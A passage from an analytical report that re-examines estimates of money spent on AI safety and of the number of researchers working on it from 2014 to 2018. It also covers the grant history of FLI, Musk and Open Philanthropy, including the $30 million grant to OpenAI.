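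Farquhar's allowance for slow university administration explains part of the gap, but a delay that leaves half the money unspent after up to a year and a half seems too long. If the teams spent a third of the 2015 payments that year, their 2015 spending would be about $0.86 million instead of $0.13 million. That would raise the field's total for 2015 to about $4 million, some 20% above the published figure, and leave less of the grant money for 2016 and later years.

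FLI's tax filings cannot settle the matter. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists expenses of $1.70 million for 2015, but FLI's annual report says $2.9 million. The figures probably differ because grants were paid from a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that pays out grants the donor recommends. FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing such a fund, and FLI's list of awards gives each sum as an "amount recommended". FLI could not have covered the $2.9 million from its own accounts, since it began 2015 with net assets of $179,000 and took in $2.11 million during the year. The two sources nearly agree for 2016, with $2.71 million in the filing and $2.6 million in the report.

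The tally also understates what FLI spent on its own activities. In 2016 FLI spent 7% of its money on outreach and 6% on conferences, about $338,000 in total, but the tally includes only $80,000. The conference money should count because most of it went toward preparing a January 2017 meeting about AI at Asilomar, California. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* gives an advance estimate of at least $150,000 for an AI safety conference, close to the $156,000 that FLI spent. Some of the outreach was about nuclear weapons, including a video that over 1.3 million people watched. Counting all of the conference money and half of the outreach would add about $160,000 to the tally.

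### Organisations and people without a line

The clearest omission is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which started in 2012 and studied several threats to humanity, including AI. It appears in the tally only through the Strategic AI Research Centre, its joint venture with FHI. Open Philanthropy's survey lists CSER but gives no budget because the centre was new. Gaensbauer reported that CSER's director complained of being short of money for operations, which suggests that the missing sum was modest. Even if CSER spent $0.3 million on AI in 2016 beyond the joint venture, the field's total would rise by less than 5%.

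The survey also lists Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which the tally omits too. The omission follows from Farquhar's rule, because the study was meant to examine how AI would affect every part of people's lives.

The tally also leaves out unpaid work. FHI's review says the Global Politics of AI group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, yet the group adds just $0.02 million to the tally for 2016. Because the tally is in dollars, it would show growth if someone started paying volunteers for the same research.

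FLI's grant competition shows how much the count depended on who won funding. About 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and nearly all of the 37 winning teams were listed in the tally. An unsuccessful applicant who found money elsewhere and did the project anyway would not appear unless somebody had told Farquhar about it, even though the applicant had described the project to FLI as a way to keep AI safe.

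### The cost of a company researcher

Farquhar's guess of $300,000 per company researcher affects the total more than any of the corrections above. The 5.33 full-time equivalents in his 2016 entries cost $1.60 million at that rate, $0.80 million at half the rate, and $3.20 million at double. The table shows the effect on the field's total, in millions of dollars, with everything else unchanged.

| Cost per company researcher | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
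|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 2.93 | 5.76 | 9.45 |
| $300,000 (Farquhar's guess) | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.50 |
| $600,000 | 3.98 | 8.16 | 12.60 |

The total for 2016 falls by 12% at the lower price and rises by 24% at the higher one. Spending roughly doubles between 2015 and 2016 in all three rows, but the companies' share of the 2016 total rises from 14% at $150,000 to 39% at $600,000. The tally is therefore less reliable for judging whether companies or non-profits did most of the technical research than for estimating the order of magnitude of total spending.

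The higher price is the more realistic of the two. MIRI's total expenses in 2016 were almost 1.9 times what it paid in salaries. At that ratio, $300,000 would cover a salary of about $160,000 and leave the rest for office space, support staff and computing. Stephen McAleese, who compiled a later overview of AI safety funding, assumed that an employee costs twice the gross salary and estimated $400,000 a year per employee for DeepMind and $600,000 for OpenAI. His figures are for the early 2020s, after several years of rising pay, so they probably overstate 2016 costs.

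The estimate depends as much on the number of researchers as on the cost of each. If DeepMind's three late hires worked for one month each in 2016, the company had 1 + 3/12 = 1.25 full-time equivalents that year, not 3.33. At $300,000 per full-time equivalent, its entry would fall from $1.0 million to about $0.38 million, and the field's total would fall to $5.9 million.

These checks put the 2016 total between $5.2 million and $7.9 million, a range that includes the published $6.56 million. Removing the two double counts, taking two thirds of FHI's budget and adding the missing part of FLI's own spending gives about $6.3 million. Assuming late hiring at DeepMind and a cost of $150,000 per company researcher lowers this to the bottom of the range, and using Farquhar's staffing and $600,000 per researcher raises it to the top. Only errors larger than any found in the records would change the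 published total by a factor of two. The range leaves out CSER, unpaid work and any change to the timing of FLI's grants.

Total spending alone doesn't show whether a researcher's move to a company added work or only raised the field's costs. Jan Leike, for example, joined FHI in 2016 and left for DeepMind the same year. Suppose his post at Oxford cost $80,000 a year and his post at DeepMind cost $300,000. If he continued the same research and FHI left his old post empty, the field's yearly spending would rise by $220,000 while its output stayed the same. If FHI hired a successor for $80,000, spending would rise by $300,000 and the field would have gained a researcher.

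MIRI's average cost per researcher was higher, so a move from there looks less dramatic, but the average overstates what MIRI would save in the short run. It includes rent and support staff, which MIRI would still have to pay for after a researcher left. The saving would be closer to a salary, and salaries there were low. MIRI paid its executive director $70,000 in 2016.

Researchers moving to companies from lower-cost posts explain only part of the field's growth. The companies' entries rose by $0.90 million in 2016, equivalent to three more researchers at $300,000 each. If all three had come from posts that cost $80,000 and nobody had replaced them, the higher cost of the same work would account for $0.66 million, a fifth of that year's $3.28 million increase.

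Farquhar raised the opposite possibility in a footnote to the version that AI Impacts published, writing that a researcher at DeepMind might conceivably be ten times as valuable as the same person elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy's staff assessed MIRI, they and their advisers suspected that safety research goes best close to the most advanced work on AI capabilities, though they called this an intuition. If they were right, the extra cost of a company researcher would bring a real benefit, but a tally of spending could not measure it.

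### Should academic research count?

A wider definition of AI safety would change the tally more than any of these corrections. University researchers do a great deal of work on robustness, verification and transparency, which means helping people understand why an AI system reached a decision. The tally leaves out nearly all of this work, but AI systems that fail less often in unfamiliar conditions are useful whatever their designers intended.

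People in the field agreed that these subjects mattered. In Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, its scientific advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt recommended research on making machine learning systems robust to changes of context and making their decisions easier to understand. Open Philanthropy wrote that sustained progress in such areas could reduce the risk of losing control of future systems. By that standard, much ordinary computer science was already contributing to AI safety.

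In 2020, Gavin Leech turned this point into a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guesses. He argued that academia is so large, and does so much research close to AI safety, that its contribution remains large even after a heavy discount for weak relevance. He estimated that it was roughly equal to the contribution of the effective altruism movement, whose donors and researchers were behind much of the deliberate effort. Adding an equal amount to the 2016 tally would double it to about $13 million. Academia's contribution relative to deliberate spending could have been even larger in 2016, because academia was already large and deliberate spending was much smaller than in 2020.

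The calculation has a simple form:

academic contribution = spending on related research × value of each dollar relative to a dollar of deliberate safety work

The US National Science Foundation alone spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. If a tenth of this goes to robustness, verification and transparency, and each of those dollars is worth ten cents of deliberate safety work, the contribution is $10 million, more than the tally's total for 2016. If the share is a twentieth and each dollar is worth two cents, the contribution is $1 million. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which is closer to the truth.

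McAleese's estimate of academic funding for AI safety in the early 2020s was very uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The lower figure includes only academics within effective altruism, while the upper one also includes researchers outside it. The upper figure is about 290 times the lower, whereas checking the tally's own lines for 2016 gives a range whose upper end is 1.5 times its lower end. His cautious best guess was about $1 million a year, before a new US government programme added $10 million in 2023. He kept the guess low partly because he tried to exclude work paid for by effective altruist funders, who he believed supported most of the university groups he listed.

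Defenders of the narrow count reply that this research was not aimed at the problem and would have happened anyway. Its different aim is a reason to give it less weight. A method that makes an image classifier more reliable may do nothing about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, and a researcher who never considers that danger is unlikely to choose the project that would address it. But the field's own advisers recommended some of the same subjects, so the difference in aim doesn't justify excluding the research entirely.

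The second point is how much difference a donor or researcher makes. *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, a guide for donors who had already chosen to focus on AI risk, tries to judge whether AI researchers with no concern about safety would probably have produced a given paper anyway. If so, a donor who funds the paper achieves little, however useful it is.

Some of the research in the tally is hard to count as AI safety work. FLI's report for 2016 lists two papers from David Parkes's grant at Harvard, which Farquhar classed as AI strategy, on protecting the privacy of individuals' data in statistical learning. It also lists an article in *Science* on the ethics of driverless cars, supported by Francesca Rossi's grant. These are established topics with other sources of funding. Stuart Russell's grant, by contrast, supported a paper on how a machine and a person can work together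 to establish what the person wants, which bears directly on the danger that worried AI safety researchers.

According to Farquhar's schedule, university teams spent about $1.16 million of FLI's money on technical research in 2016. If half of that work would have happened without the grants, applying the test consistently would remove $0.58 million, or 9%, from the tally. The one-half figure is a guess, but the test would clearly exclude some of the work Farquhar included as well as the work he left out.

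Mainstream research is still relevant to someone choosing a career even if it would have happened anyway, because work that others will do leaves less for a newcomer to add. 80,000 Hours recognised this in its scoring of solvability.

The definitions therefore measure different things. The narrow total estimates how much people spent because they were worried about existential risk from AI, which a donor needs to know to see how far that concern had spread and who was already funding work on it. A total that includes academic work at a discount estimates how much useful research was under way, whatever its motive, and a newcomer needs it to judge how much was left to do. Applying the "anyway" test to every project gives the amount of research that existed only because somebody cared about the risk, which is the figure to use in judging what the field's donors achieved with their money.

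## How many people worked on AI safety?

The equivalent of 20 to 30 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety in 2016, and perhaps 40 to 70 by 2018. These ranges come from a few partial counts by people in the field and from later estimates that work backwards from current staff lists. Two of those later estimates, both by Stephen McAleese, differ by a factor of four for 2016.

### Counts made at the time

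Farquhar gave the first figures by organisation, based partly on anecdotes about hiring. In his tally, as published by AI Impacts, MIRI was the largest group, with 7 research fellows at the end of 2016, and DeepMind probably had 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTEs). He gave a range of 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI and Google Brain, and his spreadsheet lists 0.5 for Google Brain and 1.5 for OpenAI. These figures add up to 12 to 13 full-time researchers across the four groups.

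The four groups do not include the university teams with grants from the Future of Life Institute. According to Farquhar's schedule, those teams spent about $1.16 million on technical research in 2016. If a year of a university researcher's time cost between $80,000 and $150,000, the money paid for 8 to 15 FTEs. Adding them to the four groups gives 20 to 28 FTEs, and including FHI's few technical researchers raises the top of the range to about 30.

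MIRI and FHI, where Farquhar found almost all the work in 2014, together probably had 7 to 10 people researching AI safety that year. Farquhar gave no headcount, so this estimate is based on the size of the two institutes. If MIRI spent as much per researcher as it did in 2016, about $250,000, its 2014 budget of $0.95 million paid for about four. FHI grew from 5 to 16 staff between 2011 and 2015, according to Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. That growth included project managers and administrators, and Wiblin estimated that around half the staff of a research organisation do such supporting work. FHI would then have had six or seven researchers in 2014, some of whom worked on other subjects.

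Wiblin's profile is also the source of the most widely repeated figure, that "fewer than 100 people" worldwide were working on making AI safe. The profile cites the same note for this figure and for global spending of $9 million in 2017. That spending figure matches the lower of Farquhar's two totals for the year, so the headcount is probably based on Farquhar's work too. The headcount is only an upper limit, and Wiblin didn't say whether it included support staff. If it did, and half of the people were in supporting roles, there were fewer than about 50 researchers.

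In 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a lower figure for 2017. He wrote that the number of technical researchers had grown from about 30 in 2017 to about 100 in 2022, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). Todd reached the 2022 figure by multiplying ten groups by ten researchers per group, so both numbers are round guesses. But the 2017 figure is close to what Farquhar's figures imply for the end of 2016.

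The fullest count from the period was made in September 2018 by SoerenMind, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong. It listed 37 researchers focused on safety, not including those at MIRI, and another 38 who worked on it part time. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), put its Berkeley branch at 8 to 11 people for 2018. The estimate is a range because members divided their time in different ways.

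AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building on 23 October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik, lists people in AI safety and the positions they have held. Rice looked for anyone with original public writing on AI safety, even just a couple of blog posts, which he acknowledged was a fairly low bar. He also added office managers at AI safety organisations. For organisations concerned with several global risks, he tried to include only the people who worked on AI, but added everyone if he couldn't identify them. However, he listed few interns, former employees or independent researchers.

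The list is hard to use for counting people active in a given year because Rice could not find start and end dates for many positions. For *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech took a raw count of 778 people from the site, but he warned that many were inactive or worked on other existential risks. The site's last big update had been in 2018. The raw count is about eight times 80,000 Hours' ceiling for 2017, mostly because of who is on the list.

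### Who belongs in a count?

The 2018 estimate depends most on how part-time researchers are counted. If MIRI had between 7 and 12 researchers that September, SoerenMind's list gives 44 to 49 people focused on safety and 82 to 87 people in all. If the part-timers gave between a fifth and half of their time, they contributed 8 to 19 FTEs, for a total of 52 to 68. The same list can therefore support an answer anywhere from 44 to 87. Leech found a similar mixture two years later. He counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, but knew of only 37 who worked on AI safety full time.

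Students are also hard to count, because a doctoral student may already be doing useful research or may still be learning how. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, left out people who were building skills for a later job. McAleese's 2022 count includes master's and doctoral students and people on training programmes under "other", a category he put at 80 researchers, with a range of 15 to 150. This was by far the largest category in his total of 277 technical researchers. He put CHAI at 25, with a range of 5 to 50, and a reader objected that many of the people on CHAI's website did not do safety research.

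Hilton also counted support staff separately, estimating that about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI and about 800 more had complementary roles. The second figure is extremely uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357. Including support staff would triple the size of the field on Hilton's central estimates, and double it on Wiblin's rule that support staff make up around half of an organisation.

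The main difficulty in counting strategy researchers is deciding how much of a broad institute's work to include. In 2022, McAleese first estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 10 such researchers, with a range of 5 to 70, then cut the estimate to 4 after a reader went through its staff page. His next count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed 25. He posted it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where a member of the centre's staff replied that he thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, or about six people. FHI complicates the count for earlier years because McAleese classed all its researchers as technical, while Farquhar classed all its money as strategy. Adding Farquhar's strategy figures to McAleese's technical ones would therefore count FHI twice.

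Companies did not publish lists of their safety staff, so outsiders had to infer the numbers. McAleese counted the distinct authors on DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety publications and combined these counts with other evidence, such as LinkedIn. Author counts can mislead badly when a team is small. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain, so an author count would put at least three safety researchers there in 2016. Farquhar estimated half of one person's time. Author counts also miss safety researchers who published nothing that year.

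These difficulties remained when the field was larger and people had more data. Hilton estimated the number of technical researchers in 2022 in three ways: from AI Watch, from Leech's calculation and from McAleese's list. After he had adjusted all three to the same definition, they gave averages of 196, 580 and 267 FTEs. He took the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together:

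(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

The corresponding figure for strategy and governance was about 107, which brought the total to roughly 400. Hilton's earlier estimate of 300 took him three or four hours, and the new one took about two days. He doubted that more work would help, because much of the uncertainty was about who should count and because no plausible answer would have changed his view that the problem was neglected.

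The highest of his three figures comes from Leech's method, which includes mainstream academics. Leech started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes current systems safer. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. There is little evidence for the size of any of these shares, but if, for illustration, C is 80%, CS 5%, S 2% and SL 10%, the relevant share is 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.6%, or 540 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than deliberate safety work, which makes the 540 equivalent to 108 deliberate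 safety researchers. That would still be more than SoerenMind's entire list from two years earlier.

### Working backwards from later staff lists

McAleese has twice estimated how the number of technical researchers changed over time. Both times he listed the organisations he knew of, with each one's founding year and current number of researchers, and made an assumption about its size in the years between. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero to its current size. In September 2025, for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he assumed that each had always been its current size.

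The organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2015 have a combined 56 FTEs, including 30 at DeepMind. A reader named Daniel, who was around the field at the time, thought this too high and recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed, explaining that his rule gave DeepMind its present staff from 2010 onwards. He suggested it would be more realistic to assume that each organisation started with one researcher and grew steadily, but added that this would be inaccurate for organisations that grew quickly and then levelled off.

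Two invented organisations show how each rule goes wrong. A company laboratory that started in 2010 has 3 safety researchers in 2015 and 30 in 2025. An institute that started in 2005 has 10 researchers in both years. The table compares their actual size in 2015 with the estimate each rule would give from the 2025 staff list.

| | Actual, 2025 | Actual, 2015 | Constant staff, 2015 | Straight line from zero, 2015 |
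|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory | 30 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Institute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 13 | 40 | 15 |

The constant rule is exactly right for the institute and ten times too high for the laboratory. It also shows no growth between 2015 and 2025, although the two organisations together tripled in size. The straight line overstates one organisation and understates the other, so its total is nearly correct.

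Real organisations behaved much more like the laboratory. For 2016, the 2025 model gives DeepMind 30 FTEs and OpenAI 15, while Farquhar found 3 to 4 at DeepMind and 1.5 at OpenAI. The model also gives 15 FTEs to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge and 9 to Jacob Steinhardt's group in 2016. But Wiblin's profile from the following year describes Krueger as a doctoral student, and Steinhardt was also a doctoral student in 2016. McAleese wrote in 2022 that the founding years for such groups were rough guesses and that his model was fairly robust to them. That was reasonable under the straight-line rule, since a new group starts at zero and adds only a few people in its first years. With constant staff, the two groups add 24 FTEs to the 2016 estimate.

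The 2025 model gives 108 technical FTEs for 2016. Another reader asked why this was so much higher than the estimate from McAleese's 2022 model, which was below 50. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that he might still be undercounting by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the increase to adding organisations to the list and changing the rule. Applying each rule to each list shows how much each change contributed.

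| Technical FTEs in 2016 | Straight line from zero | Constant staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 list | 25 | 110 |
| 2025 list | 25 | 108 |

The new rule accounts for the entire increase. The longer list made no difference for 2016 because most of the organisations McAleese added had started later, and because he lowered some of his earlier figures, such as those for CHAI and OpenAI. The upward revision is therefore not evidence that he had overlooked people working on AI safety in 2016, though he may have.

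In 2025 McAleese described his 2022 model as starting each organisation with one researcher, but in 2022 he had written that it started with zero. Starting with one gives about 31 researchers for 2016 instead of 25. Either figure is compatible with the 20 to 30 that Farquhar's figures imply, but this is partly luck, because the model's errors largely cancel out, as in the invented example. For 2016 the model has 11 researchers at MIRI, where Farquhar counted 7, and 8 at DeepMind, about twice Farquhar's number, but none at OpenAI or the universities that held grants from the Future of Life Institute.

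Both models start from lists of organisations active in 2022 or 2025, so they omit most people who worked on AI safety earlier and then stopped. David Parkes, Michael Wellman and Kaj Sotala all held grants that Farquhar counted, but neither list includes them. Independent researchers are also missing from the early years. The 2022 model represents them with 50 people from the Alignment Forum, but only from 2018. A reader pointed out that several of the forum's most prominent authors worked for organisations already on the list, and McAleese later went through the authors by hand to remove such duplicates from his main count.

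By 2018, the 2025 model also includes work outside the narrow definition of AI safety. Its total for that year is 134 FTEs, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Leech cited the centre as an example of research relevant to AI safety but not directed at existential risk, because it didn't mention aligning human-level AI. Without the centre, the total is still 114, more than twice the number of people SoerenMind found focused on safety.

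Overstating the early years also makes the field appear to have grown too slowly. McAleese fitted a curve to the 2025 model and found growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs. A reader compared this with growth of 30% to 40% a year among researchers working to make AI more capable, and concluded that safety research was falling behind. If the field had 25 technical FTEs in 2016 and the 604 that McAleese counted in 2025, it grew by an average of

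(604 ÷ 25)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 42% a year

Starting from 20 or 30 people in 2016 gives annual growth of 46% or 40%, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact starting number. It probably overstates the growth of the narrow field, because the 2025 list includes organisations working on misuse and on the reliability of current systems. With correct early figures, AI safety could have grown either faster or slower than capabilities research.

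### The likeliest numbers

The table compares the two models with the ranges that best fit the evidence from the time. All figures are FTEs, and the last column adds strategy researchers but not support staff. The model figures come from applying McAleese's two rules to his published lists, and are not smoothed like his fitted curves.

| | 2022 model, technical | 2025 model, technical | Best range, technical | Best range, with strategy |
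|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19 | 56 | 4–8 | 7–12 |
| 2015 | 22 | 56 | 8–18 | 12–25 |
| 2016 | 25 | 108 | 20–30 | 30–45 |
| 2017 | 39 | 110 | 30–45 | 40–65 |
| 2018 | 54 | 134 | 40–70 | 55–95 |

The ranges for 2014 and 2015 are based mostly on budgets. MIRI's 2015 spending would have paid for six or seven researchers at its later cost per head, and Farquhar's company entries correspond to just over two more. The top of the range allows for university teams that began work that autumn, and it fits the recollection that at most 30 people worked on AI safety.

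Most of the strategy researchers counted for 2016 worked at FHI. If half of its roughly 24 people were researchers and two thirds of those worked on AI, FHI had about eight. The smaller strategy projects in Farquhar's tally add two to four more, assuming the same cost per person as the technical university teams. The 2016 figures are for the end of the year. An average for the year would be a few researchers lower because most of DeepMind's team had only just joined.

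The range for 2017 starts from Todd's 30 and allows for people he may have missed. The range for 2018 is based mostly on SoerenMind's list, and the number of technical researchers should be near the bottom of the range if some of the 37 worked on strategy. McAleese's figure of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, taken from an article in *Vox*, also suggests that the 2018 number was in the lower half of the range. The numbers of strategy researchers for both years are extrapolated from 2016, so the last column is less reliable than the one before it.

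For 2025, McAleese estimated about 1,100 FTEs, 600 of them technical, while *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a figure of a few thousand people from 80,000 Hours.

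## What did Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and other large funders give?

Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy committed about $62 million to work on AI risk between January 2015 and the end of 2017, not counting Musk's money for OpenAI. That is almost three times the $22 million in Farquhar's tally of all spending from 2014 to 2017. Nearly half of the $62 million was a single Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI, most of whose work was not about safety, and recipients would spend much of the rest after 2017.

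### Musk's gift and the first grant competition

The open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting prompted Musk's gift. In January 2015 he said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had signed the letter, and he committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a competition to distribute the money, and nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in all.

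In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that it planned to award about $7 million to 37 teams for up to three years. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the awards came to 7% of the money requested. The largest, $1.5 million, went to the Strategic AI Research Centre. Four grants for conferences and education totalled about $449,000, leaving a little over $5 million for the other 32 projects. FLI held back the programme's remaining $4 million for whichever areas later seemed most promising.

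The Future of Life Institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the awards at $6.5 million. The institute issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, so it may have paid out less than it first planned.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the programme's money. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected.

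The foundation also wanted to help choose the winners. Its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it.

The 2017 update also gives some evidence of how much of the research would have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. They thought the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy projects. If all 14 would have gone ahead anyway, the competition made little difference to 38% of the 37 projects. Nine others seemed both promising and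 unlikely to have happened otherwise. The staff had not evaluated any of the projects in depth. They had become more worried about applicants who described their existing work as safety research and then continued it unchanged.

### From a brief investigation to a major priority

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy's first aim in global catastrophic risks was to hire someone for biosecurity. AI was a secondary interest, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its 2015 survey of AI risk was a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look at an area to decide whether it deserves more research.

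Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that Open Philanthropy's staff had considered the field too thin to occupy a full-time specialist. But they then spent much of 2015 on the FLI competition, and by September they had the impression that interest in the subject and the number of projects were growing quickly. They hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, first as a contractor to study the field and later to work on it full time. On 29 April 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year, and he published his full argument in May.

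Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the effects to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a global catastrophe caused by an AI accident was not very likely. But he thought the possible harm was so great that even a small chance of preventing it could justify a large effort.

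Karnofsky judged the field neglected partly because Musk, its largest donor, was now putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI instead. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size who was focused on the risks. Government funders seemed to work under heavy constraints, and individual donors gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. The few organisations working on AI risk employed few people with much experience of mainstream machine learning, and mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to study it.

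To test these views, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 had agreed by May. Most had not spent much time thinking about the risks, which supports the claim of neglect. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but this is weaker evidence because a few prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical had declined to talk.

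Karnofsky did not expect to spend a lot of money at once, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff to investigate grants than of money. He said it would be betting more senior staff time on AI than on any other cause, though not necessarily more funding. He and his colleague Nick Beckstead would work on AI, leaving them less time to study other causes.

The other limit was a shortage of "shovel-ready" grants, his term for those his staff could investigate and recommend fairly quickly. He would normally have preferred a cause with plenty of them. The shortage was partly due to the neglect that attracted him, since a field with few donors has few established organisations that can use a large grant. He therefore planned to organise workshops, pay for fellowships to train more researchers, and look for new academic centres to fund.

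### The main grants up to 2018

The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants for AI risk by the date of the award.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Length and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1,186,000 | Share of the grant competition, for projects of up to three years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years, to launch the centre |
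| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2016 | $500,000 | General support, with a strong chance of renewal the next year |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Three years, general support |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | Four years, technical research |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years, general support |
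| Seven doctoral students (AI Fellows) | May 2018 | about $1,245,000 | Five years, fellowships |

These grants total $46.6 million, 64% of which went to OpenAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reported the same amount and length for its grant in its own notice. The two published figures for the fellowships differ by about 9%. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists about $1,245,000 and explains that future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists $1,135,000 in its own *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*.

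CHAI would probably not have existed without Open Philanthropy's grant. Stuart Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Most of this was already accounted for or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was fierce and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy's staff forecast a 50% chance that CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year within two years and have a reasonably good reputation.

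Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was $500,000, much less than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's recent work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda. The advisers compared the work they reviewed with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion. Open Philanthropy chose this amount partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly in recognition of MIRI's early work on the problem.

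A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field had given it a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the chance that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable now seemed better supported. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

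Open Philanthropy gave researchers at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) $600,000 a year for four years for AI safety research, according to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Yoshua Bengio had estimated that he could make good use of another $400,000 a year, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup had estimated $200,000 a year between them. The foundation gave the full amounts because it thought that MILA, already fairly well funded, could not use much more. The grant appealed to the foundation in large part because many talented machine learning researchers passed through Bengio's group before going to other universities or companies.

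The fellowships had a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy chose seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants and left them free to decide which research was most valuable. The class included Noam Brown, whose poker program Libratus had beaten top human players, and Jon Gauthier, who studied how people learn language. The fellowships are hard to classify as safety funding because the selection criteria included an interest in the long-term effects of AI, but some of the fellows' research was not obviously about safety.

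### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. The foundation instead proposed much broader funding of $10 million a year for three years in general support. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, although it expected the money alone would probably do some good.

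Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also expected close involvement with OpenAI to help it understand the field and respond to events. Open Philanthropy disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other large sources of income.

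The size of the grant drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, questioned the price of the partnership. In the discussion that followed, he considered whether Open Philanthropy had wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organisation could absorb that much. He replied that this would contradict the foundation's own statement that the partnership was the main benefit. However, the two motives are compatible, because a foundation with far more money than projects ready to fund gives up less by paying a high price for influence.

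Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

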